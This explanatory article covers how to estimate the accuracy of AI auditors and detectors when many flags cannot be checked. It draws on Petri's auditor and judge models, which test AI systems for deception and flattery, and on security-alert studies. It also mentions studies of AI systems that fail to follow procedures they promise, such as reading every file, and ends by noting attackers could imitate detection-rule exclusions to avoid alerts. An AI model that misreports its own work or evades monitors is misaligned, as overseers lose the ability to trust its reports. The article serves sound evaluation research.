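# Estimating the accuracy of AI auditors whose findings people cannot check

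## What precision and recall require, and why some flags cannot be checked

An AI auditor is an AI system that examines records or other systems and reports suspected violations of some rule. It may read expense claims, source code, scientific papers or transcripts of another AI system at work, usually because there is far more material than people can read. Anyone who relies on an AI auditor needs to know how many of its reports are right and how many violations it misses. Comparing its reports with a complete list of correct answers would show both, but often no such list exists, and for some reports no person can say whether they are right.

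Petri is a typical AI auditor. Anthropic launched it in October 2025 as a free tool for testing how AI models behave, and later handed it to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Anthropic has used it on all its new Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A Petri test begins with a seed instruction, a short plain-English description of a situation to test. One seed tests whether a model flatters a user who is having a manic episode. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an "auditor" model then invents the user, writes the background instructions, and talks to the model under test (the target) for up to 30 turns. It can also invent tools, such as an email account, and make up what they return. If the target resists, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. A "judge" model then reads the whole transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, citing the messages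 behind its scores. Researchers sort the transcripts by score and read the most worrying ones.

Suppose they read every transcript that scores 7 or more for deception. Each of those transcripts is a flag, meaning a report that a particular item contains a violation. Petri's documentation uses "auditor" only for the model that runs the conversation, but the accuracy of the flags depends on the whole process, including the judge and the cut-off score. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* warns that judges are not perfectly calibrated and tells users to check the transcript by hand when the scores suggest that the test itself went wrong.

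### Flags against truth

Every item falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the auditor flagged it and whether it contains a violation. For example, an auditor might examine 100,000 records, of which 500 contain a violation, and raise 1,000 flags, of which 400 are correct. The other 600 flags are false, 100 violations are missed, and the remaining 98,900 records are correctly left unflagged.

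| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 98,900 | 99,000 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

All the basic measures are ratios of numbers in this table.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | correct flags ÷ all flags | 400 ÷ 1,000 = 40% |
| Recall, or sensitivity | flagged violations ÷ all violations | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% |
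| Specificity | unflagged clean records ÷ all clean records | 98,900 ÷ 99,500 = 99.4% |
| False positive rate | flagged clean records ÷ all clean records | 600 ÷ 99,500 = 0.6% |
| Base rate | violations ÷ all records | 500 ÷ 100,000 = 0.5% |

Plain accuracy, the share of all records that the auditor classifies correctly, is not on the list because it is misleading when violations are rare. The auditor in the example is 99.3% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate.

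The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation, but doesn't define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that the term should mean precision and recall, since otherwise each platform can choose whichever measure makes it look best. They add that a single summary figure doesn't show whether a platform removes too much or too little.

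The same name can also refer to different measures. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found papers that define "false alarm rate" in three different ways: the share of harmless items that set off an alarm, the share of alarms that are false, and the share of attacks the detector misses. For the auditor above, those definitions give 0.6%, 60% and 20%. "True positive rate" normally means recall, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the glossary for a project in which Claude models look for security flaws in software, uses it for the share of reviewed findings that reviewers confirmed, which is a form of precision. Readers can tell which measure is meant by checking the denominator.

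### Why rare violations lower precision

Precision depends on how common violations are as well as on how good the auditor is. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

The numerator is the share of all records that the auditor flags correctly, and the second term of the denominator is the share that it flags wrongly. With a base rate of 0.5%, recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.6%, precision comes to 40%, as in the table.

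Now suppose the same auditor moves to a second set of 100,000 records, only 50 of which contain a violation. It still catches 80% of violations and flags 0.6% of clean records, but it now raises 40 correct flags and about 600 false ones, so its precision is about 6%. Even with perfect recall, its precision would be below 8%. To get precision back to 40%, the false positive rate would have to fall tenfold, to 0.06%.

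Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems. He imagined a small installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. If every ten records count as one event, there are 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless event in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. With recall of 70%, which Axelsson thought more realistic, precision would be 58%. With a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, precision would drop to about 2% even with perfect recall. At the same base rate, fewer than three in a thousand flags from the auditor in the running example would be correct.

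Anyone who applies a precision figure from one set of records to another therefore needs to check how common violations are in each. Petri's users set this base rate themselves when they choose the seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds with two auditor models, producing 362 transcripts for each target, and used three judge models to score every transcript. Anthropic cautions that the absolute scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly bring out the behaviour in question, and calls that number largely arbitrary. This makes a judge's precision on such transcripts a poor guide to its precision on ordinary conversations, where misbehaviour is presumably much rarer.

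### Four reasons why a person cannot confirm a flag

The arithmetic so far has assumed that somebody knows which flags are right. In the running example, reviewers can check only 400 of the 1,000 flags, and they confirm 240 of those. The other 160 correct flags are among the 600 that nobody can check. A flag is confirmable if some available procedure can show whether it is right or wrong. A flag may be unconfirmable because reviewers lack access, context, expertise, or time, or because there is no settled fact to find. More money helps with only some of these problems.

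Missing access or context is probably the most familiar obstacle. A log may show that a clerk opened a patient's file, but not that a doctor had asked for it by telephone. A flag like this, which matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation, is called a benign trigger. Software findings can also be hard to check without context. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) lists questions that a project's maintainers can answer, such as whether an attacker can reach the faulty component. It reports that of five findings from an Anthropic model in curl, a program for transferring data, one was a confirmed vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false. Money can pay for the time of somebody who has the missing information, but it cannot recover a telephone call that nobody recorded or open a file that the law keeps closed.

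Sometimes the reviewer has all the material but cannot judge it. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide to searching AI transcripts with automated scanners, notes that specialised topics often need domain experts, and points to recruitment services for medical and legal ones. Hiring an expert is not possible when an auditor reports an error in an argument that no living specialist can follow.

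Money most directly solves a shortage of time, because the facts and the skills both exist. In its search for security flaws in open-source software, Anthropic (2026) had collected 37,966 candidate findings by November 2, 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009 of those (94.2%). Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step". Review is slow because reviewers have to reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, check for existing fixes and write a detailed report for the maintainers, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

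People can check only so many flags. Erbacher considered a network that receives 2.5 terabytes of data a day, a detector that raises false alarms on 0.37% of data packets, and analysts who can each handle 12 alerts an hour. The false alarms alone would require about 37,000 analysts on duty at any moment. People also stop paying attention when too many alarms are false. Drawing on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, Axelsson concluded that most would have lost all faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false, a lower share than the 60% of flags that are false in the running example.

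Finally, there may be no settled fact to find. Dubois and colleagues suggest that one careful annotator can settle an objective question, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but there may be more than one reasonable answer to whether a reply was harmful or too flattering. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study such items in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Usually, each rater has to choose one answer, even if they think both "yes" and "no" are defensible, and the choices are then combined into a single "gold label". The label can look like a fact when it is partly a result of making raters choose. In an experiment comparing five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments, the judge selected by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

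Hiring more raters does not solve this last problem, because it only gives a better measurement of how much people disagree. A more exact rule sometimes helps, since it can turn a matter of opinion into something a reviewer can look up.

### Precision and recall need different evidence

To calculate precision, reviewers need the truth about only the flagged items. The auditor has already picked these out, and a good auditor also states what is wrong with each one and where to look, as Petri's judge does when it cites particular messages. At Erbacher's rate of 12 an hour, one reviewer could check the 1,000 flags in the running example in about 83 hours if all of them were confirmable. The 600 unconfirmable flags prevent reviewers from completing the calculation, but reviewers can list every one and so know how many verdicts are missing.

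Estimating recall requires knowing how many unflagged records contain violations. The 100 missed violations lie among 99,000 unflagged records. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of those at random will find one missed violation on average, and more than a third of the time will find none. Reading all 99,000 at 12 an hour would take 8,250 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Each record is also likely to take longer to check than a flag, because the reviewer must look for any violation instead of testing a specific accusation. Dubois and colleagues advise anyone whose scanner reports only positive detections to sample the non-detections too. Wei and colleagues accept the need but warn that the simplest way of estimating recall can make labelling extremely expensive.

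This is one reason why precision figures are easier to come by. Anthropic's 94.2% applies to findings that its models produced and outside firms reviewed. The company does not report what share of all the flaws its models found, which would require knowing how many remain in the code. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which tests an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI papers, reports both precision and recall but measures them separately. For precision, people examined all 316 mistakes that the system reported in 60 randomly chosen papers and confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). Those checks could not reveal what the system had overlooked, so the recall figure of 60% comes from a test with 90 mistakes inserted on purpose.

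Recall also has the difficulties of precision, because both use the number of correct flags as their numerator. Wei and colleagues note that a platform can calculate recall by dividing the number of violations it acted on by the total number of violations, which is the number of posts multiplied by the base rate. That works only if the platform knows which of its actions were correct. In the running example, dividing all 1,000 flags by the 500 violations gives an impossible recall of 200%, while counting only the 240 confirmed flags gives 48%. The true figure is 80%, but calculating it exactly requires knowing how many of the 600 uncheckable flags are correct, even if somebody has counted every violation in the records.

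## Deciding what counts as a correct flag

Calculating precision requires a definition of a correct flag. A flag might count as correct if the record matches the rule, if somebody tried to do harm, or only if harm resulted. The same set of flags can have a very different precision under each definition.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the security operations centre of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre is a nine-person computer security team that watches the organisation's network and responds to break-ins. Between April 2018 and July 2022, its monitoring software raised 115,617,526 alerts, each because network activity had matched one of the centre's rules.

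The researchers sorted by cause only the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards. By then the centre had improved its rules and started to block some attackers automatically.

| Cause of the alert | Share | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack (the attacker got in or did damage) | 0.01% | 1,114 |
| Failed attack | 27.4% | 3.95 million |
| Benign trigger | 48.9% | 7.06 million |
| Unknown | 23.7% | 3.42 million |
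| All alerts | 100% | 14.43 million |

If only a successful attack makes an alert correct, precision is 1,114 ÷ 14,429,534, or about one alert in 13,000. If failed attacks count too, precision is 27.4%. If any true match to a rule counts, benign triggers are also correct and precision rises to 76.3%. These figures count every unknown alert as incorrect, and counting them all as correct gives the upper limits.

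| What counts as correct | Precision if all unknown alerts are wrong | Precision if all unknown alerts are right |
|---|---|---|
| A successful attack | 0.008% | 23.7% |
| Any attack, successful or not | 27.4% | 51.1% |
| Any true match to a rule | 76.3% | 100% |

The upper limit for successful attacks is unrealistic because it would require more than three million alerts from break-ins that nobody noticed. But even if all the unknown alerts are counted as wrong, precision still varies by a factor of nearly 10,000 depending on the definition. An analyst deciding what to investigate first cares most about successful attacks, while an engineer repairing the software needs to know whether it applies its rules properly.

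### What the categories leave open

Sorting the alerts also required judgement. To identify failed attacks, Yang and colleagues relied on the centre's automatic blocking system, which acts only on patterns that strongly suggest an attack, and then removed the blocked alerts that they could explain as benign. They still missed some benign activity. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system.

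To count benign triggers, the researchers went through every category of alert with two of the centre's analysts. They included only clear cases, so 49% is a minimum. But about 2.7 million of the benign triggers were notices of events such as logging failures and new network addresses, not reports of suspected wrongdoing. Without those notices, the lower figure for rule matching would fall from 76% to about 71%.

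A precision figure also needs to state whether it counts alerts, incidents or affected machines. A single break-in, in November 2021, produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts from successful attacks. The intruder entered through a database account that had no password, then used the machine to attack others, and 1,069 login attempts each set off an alert. Without that incident, fewer than one alert in a million would have come from a successful attack. In other cases the software combined many events into one alert, for example when an attacker scanned hundreds of machines. Expanding such alerts to one per machine raised the total from 14.4 million to 49.5 million.

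Recall also depends on the definition of a correct flag. Of the 11 successful attacks that the centre knew about from 2018 to 2022, four could not be detected from the network alerts. In all four, the intruder had taken over a legitimate user's account, and the centre learned of the attack from users or other outside sources. That leaves a recall of seven in 11, or 64%, although the alerts for two of the seven are missing from the logs and appear only in the incident reports. Recall would be lower if only alerts raised before the break-in counted, because in November 2021 the software raised no alert until the intruder was already inside. The figure also excludes successful attacks that nobody discovered.

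These results come from one research centre with a partly open network, where legitimate connections may come from anywhere in the world. The data cover only network alerts, not those from software on individual machines, and one of the researchers works at the centre. The percentages may differ at other organisations, but their order should be the same, because each broader definition accepts everything the narrower ones accept.

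### False alarms and benign triggers

Security analysts already make part of this distinction. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently report a security event when there was none, and two disagreed. In the interviews, however, analysts attributed most of their false positives to "benign triggers", which are correct alerts that the organisation chooses to ignore. For example, a tool may report a vulnerable version of Java that the organisation keeps because an old system depends on it. The analysts used "false alarm" for an alert with no real security event behind it.

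The "99%" in the title is therefore easy to misread. The study collected analysts' opinions and did not count alerts, and the researchers recruited participants through senior managers, not at random. Even an exact figure would not mean that the software was wrong 99% of the time. If 99 of every 100 alerts were false positives and more than half of those were benign triggers, the software would have applied its rules correctly in at least 51 of those 100 alerts.

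This may also help explain why security staff in earlier interviews by Kokulu and colleagues did not regard false positives as a major problem, although academic researchers generally did. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the term "false positive" is too vague for either group to be clearly right. Analysts lose time on both false alarms and benign triggers, but reducing false alarms requires a better detector, while reducing benign triggers requires more information about the organisation or a list of exceptions.

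Suppose 300 of the AI auditor's 600 false flags in the running example are benign triggers. Its precision is 40% if a flag has to identify real wrongdoing and 70% if it only has to match the rule. Recall may change too, because under the looser standard, unflagged records that match the rule but have a good explanation count as missed violations.

### When reviewers disagree

Even with a written definition, two reviewers may reach different verdicts on the same flag. Researchers often measure this with kappa, which compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

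kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means the raters always agreed, and 0 means they agreed no more often than if they had assigned the same mix of verdicts at random. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two raters.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when violations are rare. Two reviewers who each flag one record in 100, never the same one, agree on 98% of records, but their kappa is slightly below zero. Kappa can also be misleading, because a few disagreements can make it low when nearly every item has the same label. *Code as a Weapon* (2026), in which five AI judges sorted requests put to coding models, therefore reports raw agreement alongside kappa for such collections, citing earlier work by Feinstein and Cicchetti.

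*CompOrca* (2026) gives a realistic example. An AI judge went through a large collection of AI training data five times, flagging responses that did not comply with the request. Any two passes agreed on about 98% of the responses, but each pass flagged only about 3%, so they would have agreed on about 94% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.677, and 52% to 60% of the flags from any one pass were missing from at least one other pass.

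Kappa was much lower in *The Compliance Gap* (2026), which examined whether AI systems follow the procedures they promise, such as reading every file themselves. Ten people without special expertise classified 29 sessions. Nine worked from the text of the session, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.130. The tenth also consulted the tool-call log, an automatic record of what the system had done. With that rater included, kappa fell to 0.074, barely better than chance.

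These sessions did have correct answers, but the readers needed access to the log more than they needed a better definition. *Exposure is not manifestation* (Shin, 2026) and related work report that the rater with the log was the only one to come close to the true rate of compliance. The majority vote identified none of the 15 sessions in which the system had read every file. Kappa fell partly because one rater had better information than the rest. *The Compliance Gap* reports that an automatic check of the logs was at least 95% accurate at separating compliance from non-compliance, whereas six leading AI models that read only the text averaged between 40% and 53% on a three-way choice.

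### What "90.7% accuracy" can mean

Shin also trained a small AI auditor, with 146 million parameters, to predict from a system's statements whether its behaviour would match them. Its accuracy, measured as agreement with a set of labels, was 90.7% on 25,064 test items. This doesn't show that the auditor succeeds where people fail, because the kappa of 0.074 measures people's agreement with one another, on different items.

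The meaning of 90.7% depends on where those labels came from. In one version of the methods, the labels follow automatically from the specification used to generate each scenario, so accuracy means agreement with what the scenario's designer intended. In another version, three trained raters labeled each item, with a kappa of 0.84, so accuracy would mean agreement with people. Neither kind of agreement is the same as checking what a system did.

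In a separate experiment by Shin, AI models wrote 360 replies under instructions meant to produce flattery, emotional dependence or false memories, and another 360 under neutral instructions. An AI judge found the intended trait in only 61.4% of the first set. A detector that flagged exactly the first set would therefore have a precision of 100% if a flag counted as correct whenever the reply was written under such an instruction, but about 61% if the trait had to appear in the reply.

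The definition also affected which detector scored higher. Shin compared the small auditor with a leading AI model using AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. The auditor was better at recognising the instructions (0.804 against 0.718) but worse at recognising the traits (0.690 against 0.811). Part of the reversal arose because the larger model could answer only yes or no. When it could give a degree of confidence, it matched the auditor on instructions and was far ahead on traits. Because the trait labels came from an AI judge, some of the larger model's lead may reflect agreement between two AI models rather than accuracy.

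The best evidence about the auditor's accuracy on actual behaviour comes from a test on 32 sessions with tool-call logs. One of the auditor's outputs was right in 26 of them, or 81%. With so few sessions, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 65% and 91%.

### When more than one verdict is defensible

People cannot use logs to determine whether a comment is toxic or a reply is too flattering. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish three reasons why ratings of such items vary: raters may understand the question differently, make careless mistakes, or consider two answers reasonable but have to pick one. They proved that, even without careless mistakes, it is not generally possible to tell from forced choices how many raters would have accepted both answers.

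In an experiment with toxic comments, the data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer. Some people who gave that answer might also have accepted "toxic", but the original survey had not asked them. If none would have, the AI judge Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same decisions as the human raters on 61% of comments, and Mistral Small did so on 6%. If 40% would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched the raters on 42% and Mistral Small on 100%. Mistral Small's results would fit a judge that called nearly everything toxic. The choice of the better judge therefore depended on this unknown percentage of people.

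One remedy is to add a "maybe" option for raters to use whenever both answers are reasonable. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with a complete set of options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item with an incomplete set. Somebody must still decide what share of qualified reviewers would have to accept a flag for it to count as correct, such as at least half. That cut-off is a policy decision, and changing it would change the precision calculated from the same ratings.

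### Writing the definition down

An organisation can avoid much of this confusion by writing its definition before anybody reviews a flag. The definition should state the rule, the unit of counting, the acceptable exceptions and how to treat borderline cases. General instructions may not be enough. A second AI model given the same instructions as the judge in *CompOrca* agreed with only 19.5% of a sample of flags that the judge had raised on all five passes. Most of the disagreements were over responses stating that the input did not support an answer, which the second model usually accepted as compliant. Adding a sentence to the instructions on how to classify such responses might have prevented many of these conflicts.

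Reviewers should record separately whether the flagged action matched the rule and whether it did harm. Suppose a hospital rule forbids staff to open the files of patients they are not treating. A clerk who opens a file at a doctor's request has matched the rule without doing harm. A clerk who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity has matched the rule and invaded the neighbour's privacy. If the log names the wrong clerk, the flag is a false alarm. Harm can also occur without a match, for instance when somebody misuses an access right granted by mistake. If reviewers record both verdicts, the hospital can calculate precision for rule matches or for harm without reviewing the flags again.

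Finally, it helps to sort the flags by what could confirm them.

| What could confirm the flag | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A machine check | Comparing a system's claim that it read a file with its tool-call log | Covers only what the log records |
| An expert | An analyst recognises a scan that the organisation ordered | The expert may lack context, or other experts may disagree |
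| A later event | A break-in reveals the purpose of earlier scans | The event may come too late, or never |
| Nothing available | A flag depends on a telephone call that nobody recorded | The flag stays unresolved |

Later events can confirm a flag more easily than they can refute it. About a month before the break-in of November 2021, the attacker scanned the supercomputing centre's network on five days, setting off five alerts. Yang and colleagues could connect those alerts to the attacker only by searching the logs after the break-in. The absence of a break-in would not have shown that the scans were harmless.

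A flag can also move from one row to another. The centre deletes its detailed connection logs after two years because they take up a lot of space, and some alerts can then no longer be traced. An organisation that expects to review flags slowly should therefore save the relevant records when the auditor raises each flag.

Reviewers should mark flags in the last row as unresolved, not as wrong. In the running example, marking all 600 uncheckable flags as wrong would give a precision of 24% instead of the true 40%.

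## Measuring the people who review the flags

When a reviewer confirms or dismisses a flag, that verdict becomes the label used to score the auditor. Reviewers dismiss some correct flags and confirm some false ones. Anyone who relies on their verdicts therefore needs to know their sensitivity, which is the share of correct flags they confirm, and their specificity, which is the share of false flags they dismiss.

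*‘Give Me Structure’* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) measured both rates at a commercial security operations centre in Eindhoven. Ten junior analysts each judged 80 alerts from a set of 200, which included 22 from simulated attacks. The answer key was a senior analyst's blind verdicts on 50 of the alerts, including all 22 from attacks. The five junior analysts who worked as they normally would were right about 66% of the attack alerts and 95% of the harmless ones. Their individual scores on the attack alerts ranged from 38% to 89%.

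The other five followed a set process. They checked in turn whether the alert was relevant, whether related alerts existed, what the affected machine had been doing, and whether there was evidence of an attack. They were right about 89% of the attack alerts and, again, 95% of the harmless ones. The researchers had the first five recruits use the process rather than assigning analysts at random, so part of the improvement may reflect differences between the two groups.

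In the running example, reviewers can check 400 flags, of which 240 are correct, and so far we have assumed that they make no mistakes. The table shows how many flags they would confirm if they had the error rates from Eindhoven.

| Reviewers | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags confirmed out of 400 | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewers | 100% | 100% | 240 | 60% |
| Analysts with the set process | 89% | 95% | 221 | 55% |
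| Analysts working as usual | 66% | 95% | 167 | 42% |

The auditor is the same in every row. If its apparent precision rose from 42% to 55% after the reviewers had some training, a manager might well think the auditor had improved.

### The evidence for alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the idea that people who review a long stream of mostly false alarms become worse at judging them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 publications, defines it using three quantities that an organisation can measure: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift. Under this definition, fatigue occurs when at least one of these exceeds what the organisation will tolerate.

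Of the three quantities, only the fall in accuracy would show that reviewing alerts had made people worse at it. The other two could be high from the start because the centre has too few staff or the alerts are hard to judge. But as evidence of this fall, the survey cites only practitioner reports and the perceptions of analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed.

Industry surveys mostly cover the alarms rather than reviewers' mistakes. *How to reduce false positives across your detection stack*, a page by Vectra AI, which sells detection software, cites a 2025 survey in which more than 60% of respondents encountered false positives frequently or very frequently. This is evidence that false positives are common, but it doesn't show that they make reviewers less accurate.

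Layman and Roden (2023) tested that directly in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance*. They recruited 52 volunteers at a university in North Carolina and excluded one who failed an attention check. The other 51 played junior security analysts, and each judged 50 alarms about "impossible travel", in which somebody had logged in to one account from two cities in less time than the journey would take. Some alarms were signs of a stolen password, while others had innocent causes, such as a phone that was still connecting through its home country. A guide listed typical travel times and explained how to weigh the evidence.

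The researchers randomly assigned 25 participants to a set with 50% false alarms and 26 to a set with 86%. They did not tell the participants how reliable the alarms were or whether their answers were right.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms among the 50 | 25 | 7 |
| Median precision | 80% | 33% |
| Median sensitivity | 83% | 86% |
| Mean sensitivity | 78% | 69% |
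| Mean share of decisions that were right | 75% | 76% |
| Median time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Median precision was 47 percentage points lower in the second group, and the work took 40% longer. The difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant. Layman and Roden concluded that analysts' precision decreases as the false alarm rate rises, and that a detector with only 50% false alarms would make analysts substantially more accurate.

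However, precision would have fallen even if both groups had been equally good at the task. Suppose both groups escalated 80% of true alarms and dismissed 70% of false ones. The first group would escalate 20 true alarms and 7.5 false ones on average, for a precision of 73%. The second would escalate 5.6 true alarms and 12.9 false ones, for a precision of 30%. The lower base rate alone would therefore account for 43 of the 47 points by which precision was observed to fall.

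The participants' specificity points the same way. Calculated from the mean sensitivity and the mean share of right decisions, it was about 72% in the first group and 77% in the second. People who saw more false alarms were, if anything, slightly better at recognising them. *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, Layman and colleagues, 2019), an earlier account of this research, suggested that analysts become comfortable with frequent false alarms and learn from them what normal activity looks like. The five-point difference is too small to establish that, but it doesn't support the idea that false alarms made the participants careless.

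The experiment could easily have overlooked a real decline in sensitivity, because the second group had only seven true alarms to find and a single miss lowered a participant's sensitivity by 14 points. The task also took most participants less than half an hour, which is too short to test how people perform late in a shift. The extra time is probably the clearest sign that performance suffered, though false alarms might just take longer to judge than true ones.

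Two earlier experiments that Layman and Roden cite give better evidence that rarity affects reviewers. Dutt and colleagues trained one group on alarms of which 52% were true and another on alarms of which 12% were true, then tested both on a set with 32%. The group trained on rarer threats missed more threats in the test and also raised more false alarms. Both groups took the same test, so its base rate cannot explain the difference. Sawyer and Hancock found that people became worse at spotting malicious emails, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless. Many auditors of rare violations may produce queues with a similar share of harmless items.

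Layman and Roden's figures also show how reviewers' mistakes can offset one another in the precision estimate. With the first group's sensitivity of 78% and specificity of 72%, reviewers in the running example would confirm 232 of the 400 flags, for an apparent precision of 58%. That is close to the true 60%, but about 98 of the 400 verdicts, or about a quarter, would be wrong. Those errors would matter to anybody who used the verdicts to retrain the auditor or to decide whom to investigate.

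### Testing reviewers on known cases

To measure reviewers' error rates, somebody has to know the right answers. One solution is to insert cases whose answers are already known. In *SAIBERSOC*, Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) present a tool that does this for security operations centres. They borrowed the idea from the LIGO observatory, where scientists insert artificial signals to check that they would notice a real gravitational wave.

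The tool draws on a library of recorded network traffic, with each recording showing one stage of an attack, such as scanning for weak points or taking control of a machine. It joins several stages into a complete attack, changes the network addresses to match the organisation's, and plays the attack into the traffic the centre monitors. The analysts investigate any resulting alerts, and the tool compares their reports with the addresses and methods it used.

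Rosso and colleagues tested the approach on 124 master's students, working in 63 small groups on copies of a real university centre's system. The researchers inserted two attacks into recorded traffic from the university's network. One, modelled on the Mirai botnet, set off several alerts. The other exploited a flaw in Exim, a mail server program, and set off only one serious alert. About half the groups used the detection software's default settings. For the rest, the researchers switched off 2,753 of the 19,731 active rules. The disabled rules reported activity the university did not care about, such as the use of chat programs.

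| | Default rules (32 groups) | Fewer irrelevant rules (31 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the Mirai attack | 10 | 12 |
| Reported the Exim attack | 9 | 17 |
| Reported both | 1 | 7 |
| Reported at least one | 18 | 22 |

Both attacks set off alerts under both settings, so the reviewers were responsible for every miss. The groups found 19 of a possible 64 attacks (30%) with the default rules and 29 of 62 (47%) with fewer irrelevant alerts. The difference was statistically significant for the Exim attack but not for Mirai. This is stronger evidence than Layman and Roden's that irrelevant alerts can make people miss things. The cause was probably overload rather than fatigue, since the exercise lasted only 50 minutes.

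The low scores don't show how well professionals would do. The students had about 40 minutes of training and practice, but they knew there would be at least one attack, which analysts on an ordinary shift don't know. A group received credit for an attack if it named the right attacker and victim, even if it didn't understand what had happened.

The experiment measures sensitivity much better than specificity. Of the 162 incidents the groups reported, 114 were not about the planted attacks, but Rosso and colleagues could not guarantee that the background traffic was free of real attacks, so some of those reports may have been correct. To measure specificity, testers also need flags they know to be false.

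Some known cases are more useful than others. In *Cry Wolf*, Roden and Layman (2020) scored the alarms from their experiment on two measures that examiners use for test questions. The difficulty index is the share of people who get an item right. The discrimination index is the share of high scorers who get it right minus the share of low scorers who do. About half the alarms had a discrimination index above 0.4, which Roden and Layman counted as good. On at least one alarm, low scorers did better than high scorers. An item like that may be misleading, or its official answer may be wrong, so testers should re-examine it before counting it against anyone.

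### Right verdicts with poor explanations

A reviewer's score on known cases is a good guide to their accuracy on other flags only if they judge both the same way. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) asked five junior analysts to think aloud during 400 investigations. The analysts nearly always looked at the context of an alert, such as the network logs around it. They checked for related alerts in only 48% of investigations, and for evidence about the attack itself, such as whether an address was known to be malicious, in 58%.

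Each analyst worked in a different order, and the same analyst often changed order from one alert to the next. They also relied on memory. After about three months in the job, they would say that a certain alert usually came from a misconfiguration, but the researchers only once saw an analyst search the system to check how often an alert had occurred before.

Such shortcuts save time and are often right. But a reviewer who dismisses a flag because flags of that kind are usually false adds no evidence about that particular flag. If every reviewer did this, the auditor's measured precision on that kind of flag would reflect little more than what the reviewers already believed.

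In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave twelve full-time analysts at a European security operations centre 30 minutes to judge six real alarms from that centre and explain each verdict. Of the 72 verdicts, 60 were right (83%), but only 22 of those 60 came with a valid explanation. Four of the six alarms were false by the study's answer key, so an analyst who called everything a false alarm would have scored 67%.

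The gap was widest for an alarm that developers had set off during normal work. Eleven of the twelve analysts correctly called it false, but only one could explain why. All twelve recognised a scheduled security scan, and eight explained it, because a database identified the machine that ran the scan. Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted who explained well. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasons.

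Some of the analysts may have understood more than they wrote. They had about five minutes per alarm, which most said was too little, and they may not have been used to explaining decisions in writing. But even if they knew their reasons, a colleague checking a verdict later could not have used an explanation such as "action was prevented, it is OK". The study covers one centre and six alarms.

### How dismissals change the detector

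A dismissal can also affect what the detector reports in future. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule raises no alert. For example, one rule detects the deletion of important scheduled tasks in Windows. Upgrades to the Defender antivirus program kept triggering it, so a maintainer excluded all accounts that belong to machines rather than people.

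Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many security products draw on. They found 1,642 changes that added exclusions and 304 that removed them. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower than they began and 37 broader. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

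A good exclusion ought to stay in force, so those figures don't show that the exclusions were mistakes. Two other findings are more worrying. Maintainers were no quicker to remove an exclusion when the rule was the collection's only protection against a particular method of attack, although there were only 71 such exclusions. An attacker without special privileges could imitate 64% of the file names and locations in the exclusions, often just by choosing the right file name.

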